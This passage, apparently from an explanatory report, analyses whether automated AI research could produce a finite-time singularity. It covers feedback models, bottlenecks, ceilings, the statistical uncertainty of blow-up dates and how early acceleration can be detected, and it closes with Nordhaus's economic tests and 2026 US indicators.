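- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The gains add up to infinity.

A singularity requires both conditions. If the nth round takes 1/n months, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 months, which is barely shorter, and adds just 1/n to A, the total time is about 101 months, and A becomes infinite by then. The second case is a mathematical curiosity, since A needs some 10^43 rounds to rise by 100. But it shows that the singularity comes from the shrinking time per round, not from large gains per round.

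Doubling times can therefore mislead. They can shrink towards zero just because each round brings a bigger multiple than the last, even if the generation time stays the same. Ord recommends measuring generation times directly and suggests that governments might require AI companies to report them.

Li and colleagues get a similar result for a continuous model. They keep the standard equation but let the research workforce depend on earlier software, because an improvement helps only after a deployment delay D. The difficulty of finding new ideas still depends on the current software. If time is divided into windows of length D, the workforce in each window depends only on software from the window before, which was finite, so A can rise only by a finite amount. The same is true in every later window, so any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity for every value of r.

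Growth is still extraordinarily fast. When r is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r in every period D. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Once growth settles into this pattern, software that is a thousand times as good as at the start becomes a million times as good about six months later, and a trillion times as good six months after that. For most practical purposes this is hardly more reassuring than a singularity, but there is no t* to predict.

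Li and colleagues note that their proof depends on where the delay enters the equation. It does not cover a system with a second, instantaneous channel of feedback, or a delay that AI itself keeps shortening. In the latter case, Ord's first condition determines the outcome. Chan and colleagues report that training a frontier model can take three months or more. They mention that companies can get around this by repeatedly improving an existing model after its initial training, or by using more efficient methods that reach a given level of ability with less training. It is unclear how far either can go. Ord doubts that the fastest loops could sustain an explosion alone. An AI system that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold changes only a small part of what makes it good at research, so he expects the gains to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same.

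Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. If they reach a minimum and each round still multiplies A by a constant factor, growth settles into a faster exponential. A one-week loop that brings a 10% improvement would multiply A by about 140 in a year, compared with about 6 for a doubling time of 4.5 months. He therefore expects growth to start as an exponential at the pace of human research, accelerate while automation shortens the loop, become exponential again at machine speed, and finally level off. Only the second of these phases would look super-exponential, and a blow-up date calculated during it would be wrong.

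### When one input is scarce

The standard model also assumes that labour is the only input to research. But researchers also need computers to run experiments, and a purely software-driven explosion would have to happen with a roughly fixed stock of them. Whether that stops the feedback loop depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of one input rises by 1% relative to the other, a laboratory that minimises its costs will reduce its relative use of that input by σ%. At σ = 0, the laboratory must use the two inputs in fixed proportions.

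The usual formula for combining labour E and computing power M into an effective research input R, with equal weights, is

R = (½·E^ρ + ½·M^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The table starts from E = M = 1 and increases labour while computing power stays the same. The last column assumes that R replaces E in Jones's equation, again with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

| Elasticity of substitution | R with 10 times the labour | R with 1,000 times the labour | R with unlimited labour | Singularity? |
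|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | No |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 | No |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | Unlimited | No |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | Unlimited | Yes |

When σ is below 1, the scarce input puts a ceiling on research. Once R is close to that ceiling, more AI researchers add almost nothing, while ideas keep getting harder to find. At β = 1.01, software quality then rises roughly in a straight line, so each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before.

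At exactly σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but R rises only with the square root of labour. This halves the effective value of λ to 0.70, which is too low to offset β. A singularity would require labour's weight to be above 0.72 instead of one half. At σ = 2, growth slows at first. When software is ten times as good, its growth rate is about a quarter lower than at the start. By the time it is a thousand times as good, the growth rate has more than doubled, and from there the curve goes to infinity. An early slowdown after full automation would therefore not rule out a singularity.

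Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They model the economy as a large set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. As machines get better at some tasks, those tasks become cheap and account for a smaller share of spending. Growth then depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

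Economists now call such tasks weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example that computers invert matrices very fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that growth accelerates only when machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains.

History gives this view some support. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper on key sectors of the US economy, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that within individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Over fifty years, that gap makes machines more than four times as productive relative to workers as they were. Yet output has not exploded. Jones and Tonetti explain this with an elasticity below 1, but they assume that value in their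 model, so the absence of an explosion is consistent with weak links but does not prove them.

The strongest reply is that a weak link limits growth only while it remains. If 10% of the work on each improvement is done at human speed and machines do the rest instantly, research can speed up at most tenfold. If the human part shrinks to 1%, the limit rises to a hundredfold. For a singularity still to occur in the worked example, automation would have to cut the share of work left to humans by more than 39% each time software quality doubled. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no empirical data on which tasks are likely to stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow research.

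Adding researchers may also stop helping once there are very many of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that the computers of one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's. Such companies now employ thousands of people. If full automation suddenly multiplied the workforce by a thousand, a λ of 1.40 would raise the growth rate about 16,000-fold, and the blow-up would follow in 46 minutes. This result is absurd, so a λ estimated from ordinary changes in the number of researchers cannot hold for a thousandfold increase. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have checked these models only against growth of a few per cent a year. Epoch AI thinks limits on how much research can happen in parallel could cause a delay. If such a limit is absolute, researchers beyond a certain number make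 no difference, and growth slows as it does when computing power is the bottleneck.

Companies or governments could also create a scarcity on purpose by assigning part of the AI workforce to other work, such as safety research. Li and colleagues calculate that diverting a constant share only delays the blow-up. Diverting half would postpone it from about 17 months to 44, a factor of 2.6. But if the diverted share rises with software quality, to 47% at ten times the initial level and 85% at a thousand times, growth becomes exponential and t* disappears. These results concern only the growth equation and don't show whether safety research would keep pace.

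### Several technologies that feed one another

The analysis so far covers a single technology, which has to overcome its own diminishing returns. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends it to a network of technologies in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let the same budget run more AI researchers. The paper also adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

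Suppose software and hardware each follow Jones's equation, and AI does all the research in both fields. The amount of AI labour is then proportional to software quality multiplied by hardware quality, and there is a singularity if the returns ratios of the two fields add up to more than 1. Ratios of 0.7 for software and 0.4 for hardware would be enough, although neither field could reach a singularity if the other stopped improving. A software ratio below 1 therefore does not rule out a singularity once AI also automates hardware research.

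The economic loop can be even stronger. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the case in which AI can do essentially all work, so machines can build more machines. In the simplest version, output is proportional to the number of machines. If society reinvests a fixed share of output and technology stays the same, the economy grows exponentially, without a singularity. But if output also funds automated research, more machines lead to better technology, which makes the machine stock grow faster. Output then reaches infinity in finite time even if r is below 1, as long as no input, including raw materials, runs short.

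Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With full automation of software research and only 5% automation in the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough. The 5% figure suggests that explosive growth could begin before robots take over most of the economy.

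However, the loops that add the most strength are also the slowest. Chan and colleagues note that better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years, whereas a company can use improved software in its own research almost immediately. Ord's theorem also applies to networks. If software cannot sustain the explosion alone, each decisive round must include chip manufacturing, and there is no singularity unless the time for that step shrinks towards zero. If the predicted date is six years away, there is time for only a few such rounds at today's speeds.

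### Ceilings

Even a feedback loop with no delays and no scarce inputs would eventually reach a limit. Chan and colleagues note that r must at some point fall below 1 because AI progress will meet computational and physical limits, but that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. In the equation, a ceiling appears as a term that slows growth negligibly at first, then increasingly until growth stops. Adding such a term to exponential growth produces an S-curve, and Ord expects super-exponential growth to level off in the same way.

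He distinguishes several limits that could apply at different levels of intelligence. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The next limit down is the most intelligence that a given amount of matter and energy can support. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow. Silicon chips may reach their limits well below what physics allows, and neural networks may fall far short of the best possible algorithms. Training data may lack information that an AI system would need for some skills. Flaws in the system that started an explosion could also stall it before it reaches any of these limits.

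If the ceiling on software quality is high, its exact height hardly affects when the explosion ends. In the version of the worked example with a blow-up at 19.00 months, software reaches a thousand times its initial quality after 17.7 months and a million times after 18.9. If growth follows the equation until it hits the ceiling, raising the ceiling from a thousand to a million times initial quality delays the end of the explosion by about five weeks. A low ceiling matters much more. If software could become only ten times better, progress would stop after about 11 months and would never have been more than two and a half times as fast as at the start.

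Some quantities can reach infinity without hitting any limit. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a system stops making mistakes, this time becomes infinite, but its share of correct answers only reaches 100%. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where early equations contained an infinity that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates. A singularity of this kind could happen. Its date would be when the system became perfectly reliable at one kind of task, though the system might still be poor at others.

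## How far a date could be known even in principle

The standard equation turns r and a starting growth rate into one exact date. But research does not proceed that smoothly, because good ideas come at unpredictable times. Li and colleagues built a model to find out how much uncertainty this adds to the date, and how early an observer could tell that progress is accelerating. They present the numbers in their October 2026 preprint as illustrations of their theorems, not as forecasts of AI development.

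### Improvements that arrive at random

The model replaces smooth growth with separate improvements, each of which multiplies software quality A by the same factor, such as 1.01 or 2. The wait before each improvement is random, with an average length inversely proportional to A^ε, so waits tend to get shorter as software gets better. The waits are also memoryless, so the chance of an improvement tomorrow is the same however long researchers have already waited. Li and colleagues call this a "Good process", after I. J. Good.

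Randomness does not change the condition for a singularity. If r is above 1, the model reaches infinity in finite time with certainty, and if r is 1 or less, it never does. This holds whatever the size of the improvements.

Randomness changes the date. The table uses ε = 0.39, from the worked example of Chan and colleagues. In each row, software initially grows at an average rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. Smooth growth starting at that rate would blow up after 16.65 months.

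| Size of each improvement | Mean blow-up date (months) | 5–95% range (months) | Chance of a blow-up within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | Practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

If each improvement raises software quality by 1%, doubling it takes about 70 improvements, so long and short waits largely cancel out. If each improvement doubles quality, the date depends heavily on the first few waits, which are the longest on average. The first wait accounts for 42% of the variance in the date, and the first three for 80%. One slow idea at the beginning delays everything after it, and a lucky early breakthrough brings it all forward, so large steps also make a very early date more likely.

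These ranges are probably too narrow, because real improvements differ in size. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given mean date and initial rate of ideas, the date is most predictable when all improvements are the same size. They also work out a case in which small improvements are common and very large ones rare. If the first wait still averages 4.5 months and the mean date is still 19 months, the standard deviation rises from about 7 months to about 9.

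Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to AI research. The size of an improvement is a free parameter in the model, and Li and colleagues say it has no direct counterpart in data. The same growth equation with the same r can therefore give a date predictable to within about a month or one uncertain by two years.

### The time that remains

As the date approaches, the forecast's error shrinks in calendar time, but not as a fraction of the time remaining.

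In the version with doublings, software is eight times as good after three doublings as it was at the start, and each future wait is on average 0.44 times as long as the corresponding wait was at the start. Because the future depends only on the current value of A and on chance, the rest of the process is a scaled-down copy of the whole.

| Doublings so far | Average wait for the next one (months) | Mean time left (months) | 5–95% range (months) |
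|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 4.3–14.2 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 1.9–6.3 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.85–2.8 |

The range shrinks from 22 months to two, but its upper end stays 3.3 times its lower end. Li and colleagues prove that this ratio holds at every moment before the blow-up, even for an observer who knows all the parameters and has a perfect record of past improvements. More data would not help, because the uncertainty comes from waits that have not happened yet.

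The predicted date also keeps moving. It gets a day later with every day that passes without an improvement, because the expected wait is still as long as it was the day before. When an improvement arrives, the date gets earlier by one average wait, which is 4.5 months for the first doubling. Successive estimates do approach the true date, but only as fast as the remaining time shrinks.

For this reason, Li and colleagues suggest that any plan based on the model should depend on the current doubling time instead of a calendar date. Suppose a government needs twelve months to prepare a response and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the blow-up. It has to start while the average wait for a doubling is at least 5.6 months. In the example, that wait is 4.5 months at the outset, so a government that started then would have an 86% chance of finishing in time.

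Johansen and Sornette tried to get a sharper date from oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches. Steps of equal size produce such oscillations in this model, but if each step doubles software quality, the oscillations change the average rate of improvements by only a few parts in 10^15 at ε = 0.39. They reach 11% if each step makes progress ten times as fast, which at the same ε would take a 370-fold gain in software quality. These figures are averages over many possible histories, lined up by their actual blow-up dates. An observer within one history would not know its date and so could not line up the data this way.

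### When r is uncertain

The discussion so far has treated r as exactly 1.39. Actual estimates are far less certain, and those discussed in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) range from below 1 to above 1. In their illustration, Li and colleagues use a 90% interval of 0.727 to 2.094 that Chan and colleagues quote. They assume that the logarithm of r follows a bell curve that matches this interval. Only r varies, because they keep β at 1.01 and go back to assuming smooth growth.

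Under this assumption, the probability that r is above 1 is 0.743. If it is, the median wait for the singularity is 17.3 months, close to the wait for r = 1.39. But 15% of these cases take more than five years and 7.4% take more than ten. The mean wait is infinite, even though each case has a finite blow-up date.

Values of r just above 1 cause this. Because ε equals β(r − 1), the blow-up date is t* = 6.43/(r − 1) months with the numbers used here.

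| r | Blow-up date |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 months |
| 1.5 | 12.9 months |
| 1.1 | 5.4 years |
| 1.05 | 10.7 years |
| 1.01 | 54 years |
| 1.001 | 536 years |

All waits of more than ten years come from values of r between 1 and 1.054. Near 1, halving the distance between r and 1 doubles the wait and halves the probability of a wait at least that long. Waits of 10 to 20 years therefore add about six months to the mean, as do waits of 20 to 40 years, 40 to 80 years, and each further doubling. Because the mean grows without limit as longer waits are included, an "expected date" from such a model would depend on the longest wait the modeller counted.

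The median does not have this problem, but it covers only the cases with a singularity. Including the quarter of cases in which r is 1 or less raises the median to about 27 months. Among the cases with r above 1, the 5–95% range is very wide, from about five months to nearly fifteen years.

With doublings and r fixed at 1.39, random arrivals alone give roughly a 1 in 7,000 chance of waiting more than five years, compared with 15% when r is uncertain. Better measurements of r could remove much of this uncertainty, but no measurement can remove the randomness of future waits.

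Li and colleagues stress that their figures do not validate the interval for r or the bell curve they fitted to it. However, the mean is infinite whatever the exact shape of the curve, as long as values of r above 1 but arbitrarily close to it are about as plausible as their neighbours. A finite mean would require a reason to consider such values especially unlikely, and an interval that extends to both sides of 1 provides none.

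### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Perhaps an observer could at least tell that an explosion had begun. To find out how soon, Li and colleagues designed a statistical test under conditions that strongly favour the observer. The observer records the waits between improvements and has to choose between two possibilities:

- Improvements arrive at a constant average rate, which means exponential growth and r = 1.
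- The rate rises by a fixed percentage with every improvement, starting with the first.

The observer knows the initial rate and the percentage in advance, and decides once, after a set number of improvements. The chance of error must not exceed 5% in either case.

With 1% steps, each improvement raises the arrival rate by only 0.39%. The wait for a single improvement provides almost no evidence of this increase, because waits typically differ from their average by as much as the average itself. After 100 improvements, however, the rate is 47% higher than at the start. The evidence from each wait grows roughly with the square of the accumulated increase, so the total evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements, and twice as many improvements provide about eight times as much evidence.

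For small steps, the number of improvements needed is therefore about 3.19/ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ is the proportional rise in the rate per improvement. At ℓ = 0.0039 the formula gives 129, and the exact answer is 130. Those 130 improvements would take 8.4 months on average at a constant rate, but 6.6 months if each one raises the rate by 0.39%.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Gain in software quality by then | Average time to decision (months) | Mean time left, with 5–95% range (months) |
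|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6 times | 6.6 | 10.1 (9.4–10.8) |
| 10% | 30 | 17 times | 11.4 | 5.6 (4.4–6.9) |
| Doubling | 9 | 512 times | 17.3 | 1.7 (0.85–2.8) |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000 times | 24.9 | 0.3 (0.08–0.64) |

If progress consists of many small steps, the observer can detect the acceleration with most of the time still left. If it consists of doublings, the observer detects the acceleration only when software is already improving about eleven times as fast as at the start, which is too late to warn of a tenfold acceleration.

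The observer cannot estimate the date more accurately by grouping the same improvements into larger units, such as major model releases, because a record of only those releases contains less information than a record of every improvement. Someone with other evidence, such as an auditor who can see how much of a company's research AI is doing, could make a better estimate, but the model does not include such evidence.

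### What a real observer would not know

A real observer would not know the initial rate of improvements and would have to estimate it from the same data. Calculations by Li and colleagues suggest that this would require about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved it. With 1% steps, the decision would then come after about 9 months instead of 6.6, leaving about 7.5 months.

The strength of the acceleration would also be unknown, which is a more serious problem because a sufficiently weak acceleration looks the same as steady growth in any record of fixed length. No test can guarantee a low error rate for every possible strength, so the observer has to choose beforehand the weakest acceleration worth detecting. Values of r close to 1 are again the hardest to deal with, because they produce the longest waits and are the hardest to tell apart from r = 1.

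The test also assumes that acceleration starts with the first observation, but it would probably start at some unknown point in a longer record. The observer would also want to check the data repeatedly instead of waiting for the 130th improvement, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Keeping false alarms rare would require a stricter threshold, which would delay the true alarm. Li and colleagues leave both problems open.

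Improvements are hard to count. Li and colleagues describe a collection of mathematical manuscripts, written by an internal AI model, that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. Counting manuscripts gives almost twice as many new ideas as counting families, and some of those ideas may still turn out to be wrong. If AI also made it easier to split one result into several manuscripts, the count could accelerate even if the underlying research did not.

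The model also leaves out computing power and data. If a company buys more chips, its researchers can run more experiments, and improvements may arrive faster even without feedback from better software. Someone who knew only the waits between improvements could not tell whether the extra chips or the feedback had caused the acceleration.

### What returns over a finite range can show

Even if all these problems were solved, the test would only distinguish steady growth from one particular kind of acceleration. When arrivals accelerate in the specified way, the test is at least 19 times as likely to signal acceleration as when growth is steady. But the early part of a doubly exponential curve could produce the same signal, and so could growth with a fixed delay, which never reaches infinity.

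Ord explains that no local measurement can show whether a singularity exists, because that depends on how fast AI improves at every level of ability, all the way to infinity. Any finite range of ability takes only a finite time to cross, so the outcome always depends on how fast AI improves beyond that range.

Suppose the standard equation holds for the first 15.5 months, until software is a thousand times as good as at the start. If the equation continues to hold, the blow-up follows about five weeks later. If the growth rate instead stays constant from then on, software quality doubles every nine days and never becomes infinite. The two histories are identical for the first 15.5 months.

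Returns could also be too low for an explosion over the whole range that researchers have measured, and then increase, perhaps because AI starts to automate a part of research that had been limiting overall progress. A measured r below 1 therefore does not rule out a singularity either.

Researchers who measure returns estimate a local exponent, the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when A rises by 1%. In the standard equation this exponent equals 1 + ε, so it exceeds 1 exactly when r does. Ord accepts that a local exponent above 1 is evidence for an explosion and one below 1 is evidence against it, but he considers this evidence limited and recommends also looking at how the exponent changes.

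The trend matters because the exponent can stay above 1 without a singularity, as it does in the equation dA/dt = A·log A. That equation's local exponent is 1.39 when A is 13, the same as in the worked example, but it falls to 1.14 when A is 1,000 and 1.07 when A is a million. In principle, this decline would distinguish it from the standard equation, where the exponent stays at 1.39. But the interval for r used above corresponds to exponents from 0.72 to 2.10, a range about twenty times as wide as the difference between 1.14 and 1.07.

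Local returns are much better evidence about finite milestones. The time to a tenfold acceleration depends only on returns up to that point, which the worked example reaches after a 370-fold gain in software quality, or about eight and a half doublings. Measurements that span a tenfold gain in quality cover more than three of these doublings. Extrapolating over the other five is risky, but forecasters routinely take such risks. Ord similarly defends models with a limited range, because a hyperbola that fits for only a short time might still describe an enormous increase in ability better than an exponential would.

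In Ord's model, a proven minimum generation time would rule out a singularity. But past measurements alone cannot establish such a minimum. If the generation time fell from six months to six weeks, for example, that would not show how much further it could fall.

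## Tests on economic statistics

If machines took over research and production, the change should eventually show up in national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, predicted how these statistics would change as a singularity approached. He compared his predictions with US data and concluded that the singularity was not near. A journal published the final version in 2021. The numbers below come from his 2017 revision, whose data end between 2012 and 2016.

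### How steady innovation can speed up growth

Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and information capital, such as computers and software. Information capital improves at a constant rate. The effect on the economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is below 1, information capital earns a shrinking share of income, and growth per person falls towards zero. If it is above 1, companies shift towards the improving input until output is almost proportional to it. The growth rate of output is then

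g = h + s·Y/K − δ,

where h is the rate at which information capital improves, s is the share of output that society invests, Y/K is output per unit of capital and δ is depreciation.

Suppose h is 10% a year, s is 20%, δ is 5% and a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. Output then grows by 15% a year. Because capital keeps improving, Y/K doubles about every seven years, so the same saving rate adds twice as much new capital per existing unit. Growth reaches 25% after seven years and 45% after fourteen, although innovation has not sped up.

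Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, the same 10% improvement and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth became extremely rapid after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were also rising by 200% a year, even though almost all income went to the owners of capital.

Output in this economy grows doubly exponentially, so there is no date at which it becomes infinite. Nordhaus instead defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year.

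### The six tests

Nordhaus first asked whether consumers could cause a growth explosion by spending more and more on fast-improving goods. Using data on 89 categories of US consumption since 1929, he found that categories with falling relative prices tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In his model, consumer demand could not produce a singularity anyway, because growth could never exceed that of the fastest-improving sector.

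His six main tests concern production.

| Sign of a singularity | US data | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Business output and inputs, 1948–2014 | 1.08 or 0.66, depending on the method | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Total factor productivity, 1890–2014 | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | All income except pay, 1948–2015 | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
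| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Quality-adjusted capital stock, 1960–2012 | The ratio fell slowly | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Value of private assets, 1960–2012 | Up from 4.6% to 10.1%, including research and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Productivity accelerates outside the computer industry | Productivity by industry, 1987–2014 | No general acceleration | Negative |

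The elasticity of substitution matters most in the model, but it is the parameter that the data constrain least. Nordhaus estimated it at 1.08 when he assumed that technology favoured neither input, and at 0.66 when he allowed a steady bias. The earlier estimates he reviews range from about 0.7 to 1.25.

The last test looks for progress that statisticians have missed, using total factor productivity, the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. If statisticians had missed large improvements in the computers that airlines buy, for example, airlines would produce more than their recorded inputs could explain, and their measured productivity would jump. Nordhaus found no such pattern across industries. Even in computer manufacturing, productivity growth slowed from 11.0% a year before 2000 to 4.5% afterwards.

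This check does not cover technology that consumers buy directly, which made up about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus calculates that if the statistics missed ten percentage points of annual productivity growth in this technology, they would understate growth in the whole economy by only 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25 points (2.5% of ten). That is a quarter of measured productivity growth in 2000–14, but still far too small to hide explosive growth.

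Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive results to estimate how far away the singularity was. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income passes 80%. At the recent pace, the share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to dominate the capital stock.

### Would the signs come early enough?

Robin Hanson, who described economic history as a series of exponential phases, took the results as evidence against Nordhaus's model. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that it is far from the only possible economic model of a singularity but sets a good standard. He asks whether anyone can find a simple model that fits the data better. Nordhaus's model does not include AI that automates research, so rejecting it does not count against models that do.

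The straight-line extrapolation is also a problem because capital's share rises faster in Nordhaus's model as growth picks up. Running his equations from a share of 40% and the recent rate of increase, with an elasticity of 1.25, brings the 80% threshold forward from about 85 years to about 60. But this requires growth to start at around 4% a year, well above the actual rate, which suggests that something else was raising capital's share. Nordhaus mentions housing and measurement errors as possible reasons.

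The tests would give much less warning if AI suddenly became able to replace workers in many jobs, because elasticities estimated from earlier decades would no longer apply. In a forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant objects that it relies on a small amount of fairly short-term data and a very opinionated model of technological change. The participant still expects stagnation to continue for some time because periods of slow growth tend to persist.

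In Nordhaus's defence, he was asking whether the economy is approaching a singularity, and faster progress inside AI companies does not show that until it raises output elsewhere. He also wanted the tests to be updated as new data arrive. They are more useful for tracking the trend than for ruling out a break in it decades ahead.

### The indicators in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps a scoreboard of twelve US indicators. The researchers kept three of Nordhaus's six tests. They dropped the elasticity and hidden-productivity tests because both are hard to measure regularly, and the ratio of capital to output because they expect it to fall eventually as each unit of capital produces more.

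| Evidence for a transformation, 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
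| Contradictory | None |

The researchers see no decisive evidence of a transformation. They rate indicators by comparing recent values with a range of simulated outcomes centred on the 2010 level. A trend that began before 2020 can therefore earn a "strong" rating just by continuing, and both indicators rated strong are trends of this kind.

The supply-chain measures come closer to testing whether machines can reproduce without people. They measure the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital at the producer, its suppliers and their suppliers. A share of 100% would mean that no stage of production needed human labour. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly.

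Official figures since then show a modest improvement in productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports that nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. According to The Tribune (2026), growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The Tribune also reports 3.6% growth in the third quarter, but this is an annualised rate for a single quarter, and quarterly figures are volatile. Financial Mindset (2026), a blog, quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate of 2.7% for 2025 and his claim that an AI productivity take-off is finally visible. Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford lab whose tracker still rated productivity as neutral in July.

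Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The other 47% went to capital and other non-labour income. If that share rose by half a point a year, it would reach 80% in about 66 years, so Nordhaus's estimate of roughly 2100 has barely changed.

Two readings have changed direction since his study:

- Labour productivity growth has picked up, although the faster period began three years before the release of ChatGPT.
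- Information equipment, which had lost ground within the capital stock between 1990 and 2012, has regained the share of business equipment it had in the early 2000s.

AI investment probably explains much of the recovery in information equipment. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) puts US investment in computing equipment at roughly $400 billion a year, nearly three times its 2023 level. AI investment is a less convincing explanation for the rise in capital's share of income, which began long before the boom. The rise in productivity also started too early for AI to account for all of it.

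The AI investment boom has added little to measured GDP because imports of computers have risen almost as much as investment. Epoch AI shows that part of this offset comes from a gap in the accounting. For example, Nvidia might pay foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sell it abroad for $40,000. A foreign company might then build the chip into a server that an American data centre buys for $50,000. US statisticians would record $50,000 of investment and $50,000 of imports, which cancel out, but no export for the $30,000 of value that Nvidia added. Epoch AI estimates that this gap lowered measured GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. If Nvidia's profits kept growing exponentially, the gap could approach two percentage points a year by the end of 2028.

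Investment is also evidence of what companies expect. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and would risk bankruptcy if profits did not grow to match. In their model, the planned spending makes sense if a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7, which would be a very large gain for one sector but far short of a singularity.

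### Whether GDP could show a singularity

Even perfectly recorded GDP might not show a singularity, because the result depends on how statisticians combine quantities of very different goods into one number. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* describes the textbook method, which values every year's goods at the prices of one fixed year. A good that becomes almost free can then dominate the total, because its quantity still counts at the old, high price. US statisticians therefore use chain-weighting, which keeps updating the weights. This makes growth in real GDP roughly the average growth of all goods, weighted by their current shares of spending.

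In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell explains a drawback of using GDP growth as a test. His example is an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows by 1% a year. People still have all the food they would have had, plus music, so they are better off. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a larger share of their money on quartets, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

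In a more extreme example, every good has its own finite-time singularity. Goods become free and unlimited one after another, and people spend their money on those that are still scarce. For a good that is i units of time away from its singularity, with i between 0 and 1, the spending share and growth rate are

share = −4i·log i and growth = −1/(i·log i).

Their product is 4 for every good, however fast that good is growing. GDP growth is therefore constant at 400% per unit of time, or 4% a year if the unit is a century. An economist who looked only at GDP would see steady exponential growth while one good after another became infinitely abundant.

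Trammell distinguishes the problem with the quartets from ordinary problems in measuring new and free products. The ordinary problems can in principle be solved by asking people how much money they would accept to give a product up, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do in a project called GDP-B. Such surveys would not solve the problem with the quartets, which arises because people change what they spend money on as they get richer.

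AI shows that a sector can grow very fast and still add little to measured GDP growth. Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) treats AI as a separate part of the economy. Their policy brief for the Peterson Institute (PIIE, 2026) estimates AI's output at about $250 billion in 2025, or about 0.8% of US GDP, growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. Growth is this high partly because more efficient chips provide more computing per dollar (Conversable Economist, *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?*, 2026). If a sector with that share of GDP grew 27-fold in a year, it would add only about three percentage points to GDP growth under quarterly chain-weighting. Official figures are unlikely to show even that, because they do not track AI as a sector and companies use much of its output to make other goods and services.

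GDP might still grow explosively. Trammell regards growth about a million times faster than today's as a natural central case if machines can do everything, including building more machines. But he gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or human contact, permanently holds GDP back before its growth has risen more than tenfold. Overall, he gives about a 50% chance that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate. Explosive GDP growth would therefore be strong evidence of a transformation, but its absence would be much weaker evidence against one. Capital's share of income avoids the weighting problem because it compares dollar amounts from the same year.

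### Interest rates as a forecast
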